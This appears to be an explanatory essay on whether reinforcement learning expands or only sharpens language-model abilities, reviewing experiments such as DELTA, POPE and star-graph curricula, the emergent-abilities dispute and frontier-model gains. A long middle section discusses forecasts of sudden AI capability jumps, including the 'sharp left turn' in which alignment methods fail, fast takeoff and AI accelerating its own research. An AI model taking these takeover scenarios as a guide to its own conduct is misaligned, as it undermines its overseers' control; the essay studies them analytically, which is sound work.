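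Accuracy before reinforcement learning can also be a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. In Song and colleagues' puzzle experiments, a model trained in separate stages was more accurate than every mixed model before reinforcement learning, but the best mixed models overtook it afterwards. Pass@k may be a better guide because it counts problems that the model solves only occasionally. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, including when they varied model size or pretraining data.

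Under the chess formula, two models with the same loss can also perform very differently if one has had much more reinforcement learning. A forecast therefore needs to include both the loss and the planned amount of reinforcement learning, and developers have to estimate the effect of each from earlier runs with similar data and tasks.

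## Training on problems the starting model never solves

Under the strong version of the prerequisite view, a model that fails a problem in all of a large number of attempts will not learn to solve it through reinforcement learning. Plain training on such problems cannot test this, because the model earns no reward to learn from, whichever version is right. Researchers have therefore tried giving partial credit, adding easier problems or supplying part of a solution, among other methods. In several cases the model went on to solve the problems, and in one it did so very suddenly.

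### An invented programming language

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming problems called DELTA. Some come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a string of coloured symbols such as BRRB for blue, red, red, blue. The game shows factories as pictures. Sun and colleagues replaced these with a new text language, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining.

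The language has two main kinds of instruction. A puller removes the first symbol on the tape, and that symbol's colour determines the next instruction. A painter adds a symbol to the end of the tape. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR, anywhere and reject it otherwise.

HAS has 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned to follow instructions, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. It failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was very likely below about 0.02%.

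### From partial credit to pass or fail

Sun and colleagues first used GRPO in the ordinary way, rewarding a program only if it passed every test case. Each step covered 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, but the model made no progress.

They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test. Partial credit can mislead on these problems, because a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

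Sun and colleagues used the two rewards in sequence, starting with partial credit as a warm-up and then switching to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the final model solved the whole test set.

Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model from another family on HAS, and when they trained the Qwen model on two other kinds of problem. In one of those runs, the success rate collapsed when training continued long after the jump. Putting earlier successful programs back into the training data made the jump happen sooner, but the model then improved more slowly. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump happen sooner, but made training less stable.

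### Why success can jump while the model changes gradually

A jump like this can happen without any sudden change in how the model learns. The number of successes that pass-or-fail training can reinforce in a step depends on the model's current success rate, p. When p is tiny, training rarely pushes the model in the right direction, but each push raises p, so the next one comes sooner.

A small simulation reproduces the shape. Suppose every problem needs the same strategy, which the model carries out correctly with probability p. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average update raises the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). If p starts at 0.1% and each step adds 2p(1 − p) to the log-odds, the success rate develops as follows:

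| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 0.2% |
| 400 | 0.5% |
| 450 | 0.9% |
| 490 | 3% |
| 500 | 8% |
| 510 | 59% |
| 520 | 95% |

The success rate grows ninefold in the first 450 steps, which looks flat on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, and then climbs from 8% to 95% in 20 steps. The rule stays the same throughout, and no single step multiplies the odds of success by more than about 1.65. The factor of 2 in the rule makes the flat period about as long as DELTA's, so the simulation explains the shape of the curve but does not predict when the jump will come. GRPO also rescales rewards, which would change the numbers but not the general pattern.

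The length of the flat period depends heavily on the starting rate. From 0.01%, the same rule takes about 5,000 steps to reach the jump, ten times as long. This may be why DELTA's warm-up mattered so much even though the model still failed almost every time after it. With 768 attempts per step, a success rate of 0.001% would produce one success every 130 steps, while a rate of 0.1% would produce about three every four steps.

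The simulation also assumes that all the problems depend on one strategy. HAS comes close to this, since its problems differ mainly in the sequence to look for. In a mixed training set, different problems become solvable at different times, so the average tends to rise more smoothly.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for early signs that a particular mathematics problem was about to become solvable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems and compared its failed attempts. On problems it later solved, the model had been less certain about its choice of tokens near the start of its failed responses, whereas it had settled on one approach sooner on problems that stayed unsolved.

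Many of these changes on individual problems are probably due to chance. In one set of runs, about 120 problems went from no success in 64 attempts to at least one, while about 116 went from at least one to none. This can happen when problems with a success rate near 1% are sampled again.

Zhu and colleagues also used the early uncertainty to rank failed attempts, which lets a model learn from groups where every attempt fails. They report that this raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, or about three more problems on the first and two more on the second. The model still received ordinary rewards on other problems, so this does not show that a model can learn without any reward.

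A model can also make progress on parts of a solution while its success rate stays flat. In the string-rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, shortcuts that merge several rules began to spread around iteration 5,000 but did not overtake single-rule steps until about iteration 12,500. The model found new shortcuts fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found at earlier checkpoints.

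### Grokking in the original sense

Sun and colleagues call DELTA's sudden rise "grokking", and Huang and colleagues use the same word for the plateaus and jumps in their theory. The term originally described a different kind of delay. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues define it as a model generalising long after it has overfitted its training data. For example, a network might memorise the answers to some arithmetic questions and fail on new ones, then answer new ones correctly after much more training. Liu and colleagues link the late improvement to the network forming a structured representation of the data.

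Before its performance jumped, the model in DELTA kept failing on the training problems as well as new ones, so it had no correct answers to memorise. The jump came late because the model rarely found a solution. Once it found solutions regularly, it also solved new problems from the same family. The reasons networks memorise before they generalise therefore don't explain DELTA's jump.

### How far the new skill transferred

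The HAS test problems have the same form as the training problems, so success on them is weak evidence of wider transfer. Sun and colleagues studied wider transfer with a second task, in which the model writes a program to predict the positions of balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained the same Qwen model on 6,000 basic problems of six types, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The model could already solve a few of these, so they used the pass-or-fail reward from the start. The success rate stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps and then jumped to about 70%.

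The trained model succeeded on new basic problems 70% to 85% of the time. Its success rate fell to between 50% and 75% on slightly harder versions, between 15% and 50% on the next level, and below 10% on the level after that. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had only practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity, up from almost none before training.

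This result is much better than OMEGA's, where practising skills separately rarely helped with mathematics problems that combined them. Sun and colleagues suggest that a programmer can often combine two simulation routines without a new idea, whereas a mathematics problem that combines skills may need one. The trained model still solved almost none of the special cases in which a ball repeats the same path forever, which need a different kind of solution.

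### When easier problems help

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a simpler task with no partial credit. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a given end point. In the hard version, ten branches leave the centre and each path has ten nodes. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would be right one time in ten. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was never right, so it could not reliably follow a long branch either.

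They tried four training methods on the hard graphs alone, and none ever produced a correct answer:

- Plain reinforcement learning had no successes to reward.
- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success. It estimates that chance by letting the model finish from each point, and since the model always failed, every step scored zero.
- A method that rewards progress used a second, stronger model to finish the attempts. This gave different scores to different steps, but the model being trained often fell into repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models worked too differently for the scores to help.
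- A method meant to encourage varied answers rewards the model if any of several attempts succeeds. It produced very large penalties for failure, and training either became unstable or taught the model nothing.

All four methods worked on small graphs with three branches and three nodes per path, which the starting model already solved about 20% of the time. The failures on the hard graphs were therefore due more to the starting model's success rate than to bugs in the code.

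One reason partial credit worked in DELTA while VinePPO's step-by-step rewards failed here is that DELTA's test cases can give credit to a program that is still wrong. VinePPO's scores depend on the model's chance of solving the whole problem, so when it never does, they are zero, like the ordinary reward.

Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal number of medium graphs, with five branches and five nodes per path. With this mix, the same plain reinforcement learning taught the model to solve the hard graphs. A model trained only on the medium graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, which shows that much of the skill carried over.

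Some types of easier graph did not help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When they had only two nodes per path, it learned to look up a single connection. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Mixing all the types worked, so a developer does not have to guess which type will help.

DELTA shows the same need for related problems. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic Manufactoria problems and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, rather than using a warm-up with partial credit. The model went on to master HAS after practicing matching patterns in the tape, but not after practicing treating the tape as a binary number.

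The medium graphs need the same procedure as the hard graphs, while two competition problems may have little in common. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Qu and colleagues, who found that adding easier mathematics problems made a model worse at hard ones.

### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, gives the model the opening of a human-written solution. They collected mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model could reach the right answer at least once. They then trained the model on an equal mixture of the original problems and copies that included the opening. The model learned only from what it wrote itself and was not trained to imitate the human text.

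The table gives results on the hard training problems without any opening, in per cent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 |
| POPE | 15.50 | 42.53 |
| Reinforcement learning with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.24 | 25.12 |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 13.98 | 36.42 |

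POPE made the largest difference when the training set also contained many easy problems, as ordinary training sets do. It also improved results on unfamiliar problems, raising pass@1 on the HMMT 2025 competition from 29.1% to 37.8%. Reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone raised it to 31.0%.

The human-written opening helps with the original problem partly because the model tends to go back over earlier steps as it reasons. While continuing from the opening, it therefore also practises reasoning it could have reached by itself. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or revisit the opening, it did better on problems that included an opening and worse on problems that did not.

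However, the first row of the table shows that the starting model could solve some of these problems. It had failed each of them 128 times during selection, but in the later test it succeeded in 0.57% of attempts. If every problem had that success rate, the model would fail 48% of them 128 times in a row by chance, and it would match POPE's pass@16 after about 100 attempts. Plain reinforcement learning also produced most of the gain in pass@1. POPE is therefore good evidence that training can use very rare successes, but it does not refute the strong version.

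### Curriculum training with a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that gives a student model harder problems as it improves. Each of the three rounds begins by sampling the student 256 times on every training problem to find those it rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the student imitates them. GRPO then trains the student on a wider set of problems, chosen so that the student can earn a reward on enough of them.

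Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models' combined failures fell from 538 before training to 350 after, where a failure is a problem that a model did not solve in 256 attempts. They solved 226 of the original 538, so they must also have failed on 38 problems that they could solve before.

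The starting model would probably have solved some of the 226 problems in a second batch of attempts, without any training. But ordinary reinforcement learning showed no average gain on the same test, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The method's design makes it hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ideas, and reinforcement learning may only have made them more reliable. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a model that imitated the teacher without any reinforcement learning. Without that comparison, the result is consistent with every version of the prerequisite view, including the strong one, because each round of reinforcement learning began from a model that had just received more supervised training.

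### A new skill or one the model already had in part?

Sun and colleagues take DELTA as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies that the starting model could not carry out. An example in their appendix suggests that the model already had part of the strategy. The starting model, when asked to find BRRR, proposed a finite-state machine, a program that tracks how much of the sequence it has seen. This is the right idea, and pretraining probably covered it, since computer science courses commonly teach it. But the model's program rejected the robot at the first symbol that didn't fit, so at best it could recognise tapes that begin with BRRR. It also left out the keywords that specify each instruction's type.

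After training, the model used the same idea correctly. Its program continued along the tape after a mismatch, and when it read a second B, it treated that B as the possible start of a new match. This is only one example, but it fits the middle version well. The model seems to have known how such a machine works, and training taught it to build a working one in an unfamiliar language.

The strong version fits the same evidence poorly. With a success rate below 0.02%, the starting model would need thousands of attempts on average to solve a HAS problem, while the trained model usually solves one on its first attempt.

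The graph experiment is also hard to reconcile with the strong version. The starting model never earned a reward on the hard graphs in a whole training run, yet it learned to solve them without partial credit or a teacher. The result is still consistent with the middle version, because the model already had some of the component skills, since it could solve one in five of the smallest graphs. The weak version predicts the result most directly, because training stalled when the model couldn't earn rewards and took it far beyond its starting point once the medium graphs provided rewards it could earn.

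*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a trillion-parameter base model trained directly with reinforcement learning. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper describes the early phase as discovering reasoning patterns that had been "dormant" since pretraining, which combines both readings. The rise in pass@1024 counts as expansion under either reading.

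One of DELTA's failures is a problem for the weak version. In PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the program must put new symbols at the front of the tape. Painters can add symbols only at the end, so the program has to move all the original symbols behind the new ones. Partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test. The model had rewards to learn from but still did not learn the task. It may have lacked a necessary skill, or partial credit may have favoured programs that were not steps towards a full solution. Testing whether the starting model can write a program that only moves one symbol from the front of the tape to the back would help distinguish these explanations.

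## Forecasts of sudden capability jumps and what the prerequisite view predicts

The success rate in DELTA jumped from under 1% to nearly 100%, but the model had only learned to write one kind of program. Some researchers forecast much larger jumps, in which an AI system becomes highly capable in many fields at about the same time. The prerequisite view holds that reinforcement learning can only build on what earlier training supplied. Whether this would make such a jump impossible, or at least easy to see coming, depends on which version of the view is right and on where the jump begins.

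### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that some team will eventually build an AI that works well far outside the conditions of its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without being trained specifically for the tasks it does best. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". His main precedent is human evolution, since humans reached the Moon even though natural selection never favoured people for their rocket engineering.

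Soares expects abilities to spread widely because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He sees nothing comparable that would pull an AI's goals towards those of its developers, so he expects the methods that controlled a weaker system to fail as its abilities spread. That failure is his main concern, but his claim about abilities could be right or wrong whether or not those methods fail.

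The turn does not require an AI to redesign itself, since humans overtook other animals without rewriting their own brains. Soares gives no date and does not tie the turn to any stage of training. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain capability thresholds, which he doesn't specify, without a sharp turn. He concedes that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects, which makes the forecast hard to test before the event.

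### Yudkowsky and Christiano on continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that the world will have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, replied that an earlier system can have almost all of a later system's technology but almost none of its effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nothing like 10% of humanity's impact. His other example is a nuclear pile, where each neutron triggers a certain average number of new ones. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if that average is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001.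 Yudkowsky expects AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold.

Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily. He expects AI's contribution to research to grow until it matches the human contribution, and estimates that AI's impact will then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. Later doublings could take six months and then three, so he too expects very fast change eventually.

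They also disagree about what AlphaGo shows. Yudkowsky points out that it contained few new ideas but broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano thinks the trend would look regular after adjusting for spending, because DeepMind put a large team onto a problem that had received little investment. He expects companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before it transforms the world, which would leave few cheap gains of this kind.

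Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet, described in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and he did lose. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model without tools or internet access and credited the result to general-purpose techniques.

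The result supports Yudkowsky only modestly, because he had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. Christiano had also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress follows trends, since automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little earlier trend to extend.

### Whether evolution is a precedent

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies. Only genetic changes pass to the next generation, and they accumulate slowly. Human culture removed this limit by letting people pass on what they had learned.

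Pope estimates the size of the effect by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, during which natural selection takes one step. Even if culture kept only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers already put most of their computing into training one large model, so they have no similar body of discarded learning that they could begin to keep.

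Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities and to leave developers time to experiment.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, partly agrees. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he accepts that evolution is a poor model of AI training and prefers to compare training with how one brain learns in a lifetime. But he thinks Pope's explanation is incomplete. Scientific progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. In discussing culture, Pope covers how people share ideas but says little about how they select among them.

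Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge which ideas make sense. AI can do something similar where an exact checker exists, as AlphaProof did with Lean. Law, military strategy and business have no such checker. Byrnes expects a sharp left turn when AI learns to judge which ideas make sense in any field and to build on those judgements permanently. In this essay, he thought the change would probably take longer than a single training run.

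RLVR provides the kind of selection that Byrnes describes, but only where answers can be checked. If the judgement a model gains from training on mathematics and programming carries over to other fields, a jump in capability could begin with current methods. Otherwise, progress in those fields will depend on other sources of feedback.

### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them capable quickly but has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. He does not expect RLVR or other additions to take them to superintelligence, meaning AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His view of language models is close to the prerequisite view, but he still expects a very sharp jump in AI capability.

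Byrnes thinks the jump will come from a learning algorithm more like the human brain's, which starts from random settings and learns from its own experience, and he compares it to AlphaZero. Such a system has to reach human level without copying people, so most of the difficulty comes before it does anything impressive. After that, he thinks it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He estimates this would take at most two years and might happen within one training run. He also expects training to need about a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022.

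Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The human genome is fairly small, and human brains changed little between the savannah and the invention of computers. This is good evidence that a general learning algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that developers will complete the last stage of development quickly. Byrnes argues that takeoff would be slow only if some bottleneck remained after the new approach first became impressive, and he cannot see what that bottleneck would be. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* objected that many of Christiano's arguments for continuity also apply to new kinds of AI. For instance, developers might make a weaker version useful before they perfect it.

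Another objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, but replies that people can overlook an idea for a long time even if it seems simple in hindsight. His examples include wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect. These show that long delays are possible, but neither problem attracted nearly as much investment as AI has.

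### What each version predicts

The strong version of the prerequisite view holds that the starting model's pass@k at large k limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. If the model solves 40% of a benchmark's problems within 10,000 attempts, training might quickly raise its pass@1 from 2% to nearly 40%, but not to 80%. Pass@1 would jump, but anyone who had sampled the starting model heavily would have expected it.

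Getting that warning can take a lot of compute. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate on a task is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million attempts with no successes. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 30 billion tokens for a single task.

Under the middle version, training can produce new combinations of skills, so the model can surprise an evaluator who has tested only complete solutions. If every task needs three different skills, a model with 10 skills has the parts for 120 kinds of task, and an eleventh skill adds 45 more. A small addition in pretraining or mid-training could therefore make many new tasks learnable at once, although training would still have to teach the model to combine the skills. No surprise should depend on a skill the model lacks entirely.

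The weak version predicts thresholds. In the earlier simulation of DELTA, a model that started with a 0.1% success rate mastered the task after about 500 steps, while one that started at 0.01% needed about 5,000. If a developer stopped both runs at 1,000 steps, one model would solve nearly every problem and the other almost none, although both failed almost every attempt at the start.

A similar threshold could apply to a whole set of problems. Suppose a model begins with 10 problems it can learn, and each one it masters brings an average of 0.9 others within reach. It will master about 100 problems in total before progress stops. If the average is 0.99, the total is about 1,000. If the average is above 1, progress can continue until the set runs out. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile follows the same arithmetic. A small improvement in the starting model or the choice of problems could move a run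 across the threshold.

None of this makes a sharp left turn likely. If a thousand tasks each have their own threshold, the average across them can still rise smoothly. Soares's forecast requires many thresholds to fall close together, which would happen if the tasks depended on one shared skill. DELTA and AlphaGo Zero show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model in one field, but neither shows abilities spreading across unrelated fields.

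### How refinement alone can produce a jump

Even if training adds no new component skill, steady improvement in existing ones can make success on a long task rise suddenly. In the earlier example of a 20-step problem, if the model gets each step right with probability p and failures are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability p²⁰. That is about one in a million when p is 50% and 82% when p is 99%.

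The table shows what happens if the error rate on each step halves in every period:

| Period | Success on each step | Whole task, pass@1 | Whole task, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 7% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 28% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 53% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 73% | nearly 100% |

The error rate follows a perfectly regular trend, but pass@1 stays near zero until period 1 and then climbs to 53% in three periods. Repeated sampling gives an early warning in period 1, when the model still fails more than 99% of single attempts, but almost none in period 0. An evaluator who tested one step 400 times, supplying the correct earlier results, would measure that step's 50% success rate to within about 5 percentage points. For a task like this, testing components takes less compute and is more informative than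 testing complete solutions.

The model would also need rewards to learn from. If it trained only on the 20-step task, it would almost never earn one in period 0. It would succeed at a five-step version about 3% of the time, so training on shorter tasks could make it better at the steps that the longer task needs.

A new habit can have the same effect as more reliable steps. If the model always notices a wrong step and retries it once, its success rate per step rises from 50% to 75%. This makes success on the whole task about 3,300 times as likely, although the model is no better at any step on the first try.

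The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the model gets all 20 steps right on half of its attempts and all of them wrong on the other half. Its average success per step is still 50%, but it completes the task half the time. If failures keep clustering in this way, raising the average to 99% raises success on the task to 99%, with no long flat period or sudden rise.

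Failures can also cluster on one step. If the model always gets 19 steps right and never the twentieth, its average success rate per step is 95%. If the steps were independent, that average would imply a 36% success rate on the whole task, but the true rate is zero until the model learns the missing step, when it could jump to 100%. Evaluators therefore need to measure success on each step and check whether errors tend to occur together.

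### The emergent-abilities dispute

Researchers had argued about sudden gains before RLVR became common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

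Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains, they argued that a pass-or-fail score can jump while the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly. When they replotted results using continuous measures, most of the jumps became gradual improvements. They acknowledged that some real jumps might exist.

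The 20-step task shows how exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains on long answers, a possibility Wei and colleagues had already raised. They also found that loss on six of the tasks improved in small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they did not think scoring fully explained the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

Later work supports a mixed answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Performance began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and this turning point remained when performance was measured by the probability of the correct choice. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that opposite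 trends can hide progress. As models grew, they at first got better at easy questions and worse at hard ones, so the average stayed flat. Performance on the easy questions then fell, and when it began to recover, the average rose sharply.

Chance can also make a jump appear. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained hundreds of copies that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

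The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so scoring did not create them. Models also had to reach a minimum size. Those with one layer never learned the general method, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. In a related test, the researchers reset part of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in 80 different ways and retrained each copy. When 10% of the data were multiple-choice questions, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others scored near zero. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format every time.

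Scoring partial progress can improve forecasts of a capability jump, but the jump can still do harm. Pass-or-fail scoring is the right measure of the consequences when partial success has little value. For example, an attacker gains little from a program that is 90% correct if it still fails to break into a computer.

### Jumps the prerequisite view does not rule out

Almost all the abilities in Wei and colleagues' study came from pretraining, with a few from fine-tuning. The prerequisite view holds that reinforcement learning depends on those stages, but it doesn't imply that they improve smoothly. If a larger pretraining run supplies a missing component, reinforcement learning could quickly turn it into reliable performance on many tasks. The finished model would then be far ahead of its predecessor, even if the strong version of the view were true and reinforcement learning had only made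 existing solutions more frequent.

Forecasts from pretraining loss would help only if developers knew which abilities appear at which loss. The loss at which earlier models gained an ability may help predict when later models will gain it, but it gives little guidance about abilities that no earlier model has had.

The view also predicts little about new training methods. Evidence from GRPO on pretrained language models cannot show the limits of a system that learns differently, as AlphaGo Zero did through search and self-play. Byrnes's forecast is about such a system, so he can accept that reinforcement learning mostly refines language models without giving up his prediction.

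Yudkowsky, Christiano and Pope all discuss another possibility, a feedback loop between AI and AI research. Even if each training run only refined existing skills, a refined model that helped find better data or algorithms would give the next run a stronger starting point, and progress could accelerate over several generations of models. Pass@k for one starting model cannot show how fast that would happen.

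### Observations that would separate the two sides

Some observations would help to decide between people who expect gradual, foreseeable gains and those who expect sudden, general ones:

- **Missing components.** Reinforcement learning might teach a model a task that needs a step its starting model could not perform, even with the correct earlier results and a good prompt. Repeated cases would count against the strong and middle versions and make sudden gains from reinforcement learning more plausible.
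- **Advance signs.** After a surprising gain, developers could retest the starting model with many thousands of attempts and check its component skills. If these tests usually revealed the ability beforehand, the surprise came from poor measurement. If they usually revealed nothing, forecasts based on the starting model would be much less reliable.
- **Breadth.** Training on mathematics and programming might produce large gains in fields without exact checkers, such as business or military strategy, within the same run. Soares's forecast needs abilities to spread this widely. DELTA's ball-prediction skills, by contrast, faded as problems moved further from the training set.
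- **Repeatability.** If a jump occurs at the same point across many random seeds, it probably reflects a real threshold. If the timing varies widely, developers should forecast the chance of a successful run instead of a single date.
- **The value of earlier systems.** Christiano expects slightly weaker systems to have large economic effects before the most powerful ones arrive. Yudkowsky expects that they may have very little.
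- **Learning without imitation.** A system might learn language and practical reasoning from its own experience, using much less computing than language models need. This would be strong support for Byrnes, especially if it went from unimpressive to superhuman within two years.

Years of smooth progress in language models would support Christiano's forecast but would barely affect Byrnes's, because Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before the jump. His claim about language models is easier to test. He says they will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, so a language model that did this would prove him wrong.

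## Sudden gains in frontier models

The strongest language models have improved abruptly several times since late 2024, when reinforcement learning became a large part of their training. Under the prerequisite view, reinforcement learning may have made rare solutions frequent, or better pretraining may have supplied new skills for it to build on. Telling these explanations apart requires testing the starting model, which companies rarely release.

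### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the easiest case to examine because the Chinese company DeepSeek published both the trained model and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes applying GRPO directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 77.9% in a later version of the paper. It climbed fairly steadily over thousands of training steps, so the gain looks sudden only when one compares the finished model with the base model. DELTA's success rate, by contrast, jumped in the middle of a run.

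DeepSeek rewarded its model only for the final answer and its format, yet the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Partway through training, the model stopped in the middle of an algebra problem, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning can lead a model to strategies that nobody taught it.

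However, Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues found the same kind of reflection in the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, when they sampled its answers to mathematics problems for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Reinforcement learning made reflection more common, but R1-Zero's answers were not reliably more accurate when they contained it.

The strong version also requires that the base model could solve most of the AIME problems given enough attempts. DeepSeek did not report whether it could. Yue and colleagues tested a much smaller base model, with 7 billion parameters, and it solved 23 of the 30 problems (77%) within 1,024 attempts, though a few of those answers may have been lucky guesses. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and could probably do at least as well, so sharpening alone could reach R1-Zero's score.

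### From GPT-4 to o1

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the company's first reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The evaluation group METR compares models by the length of the software tasks they can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives these lengths as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain (the interval is 5 to 66 hours) because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

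A rough calculation from METR's data extends the comparison to eight attempts per task:

| | GPT-4 | o1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 |
| At least one success in eight | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 |

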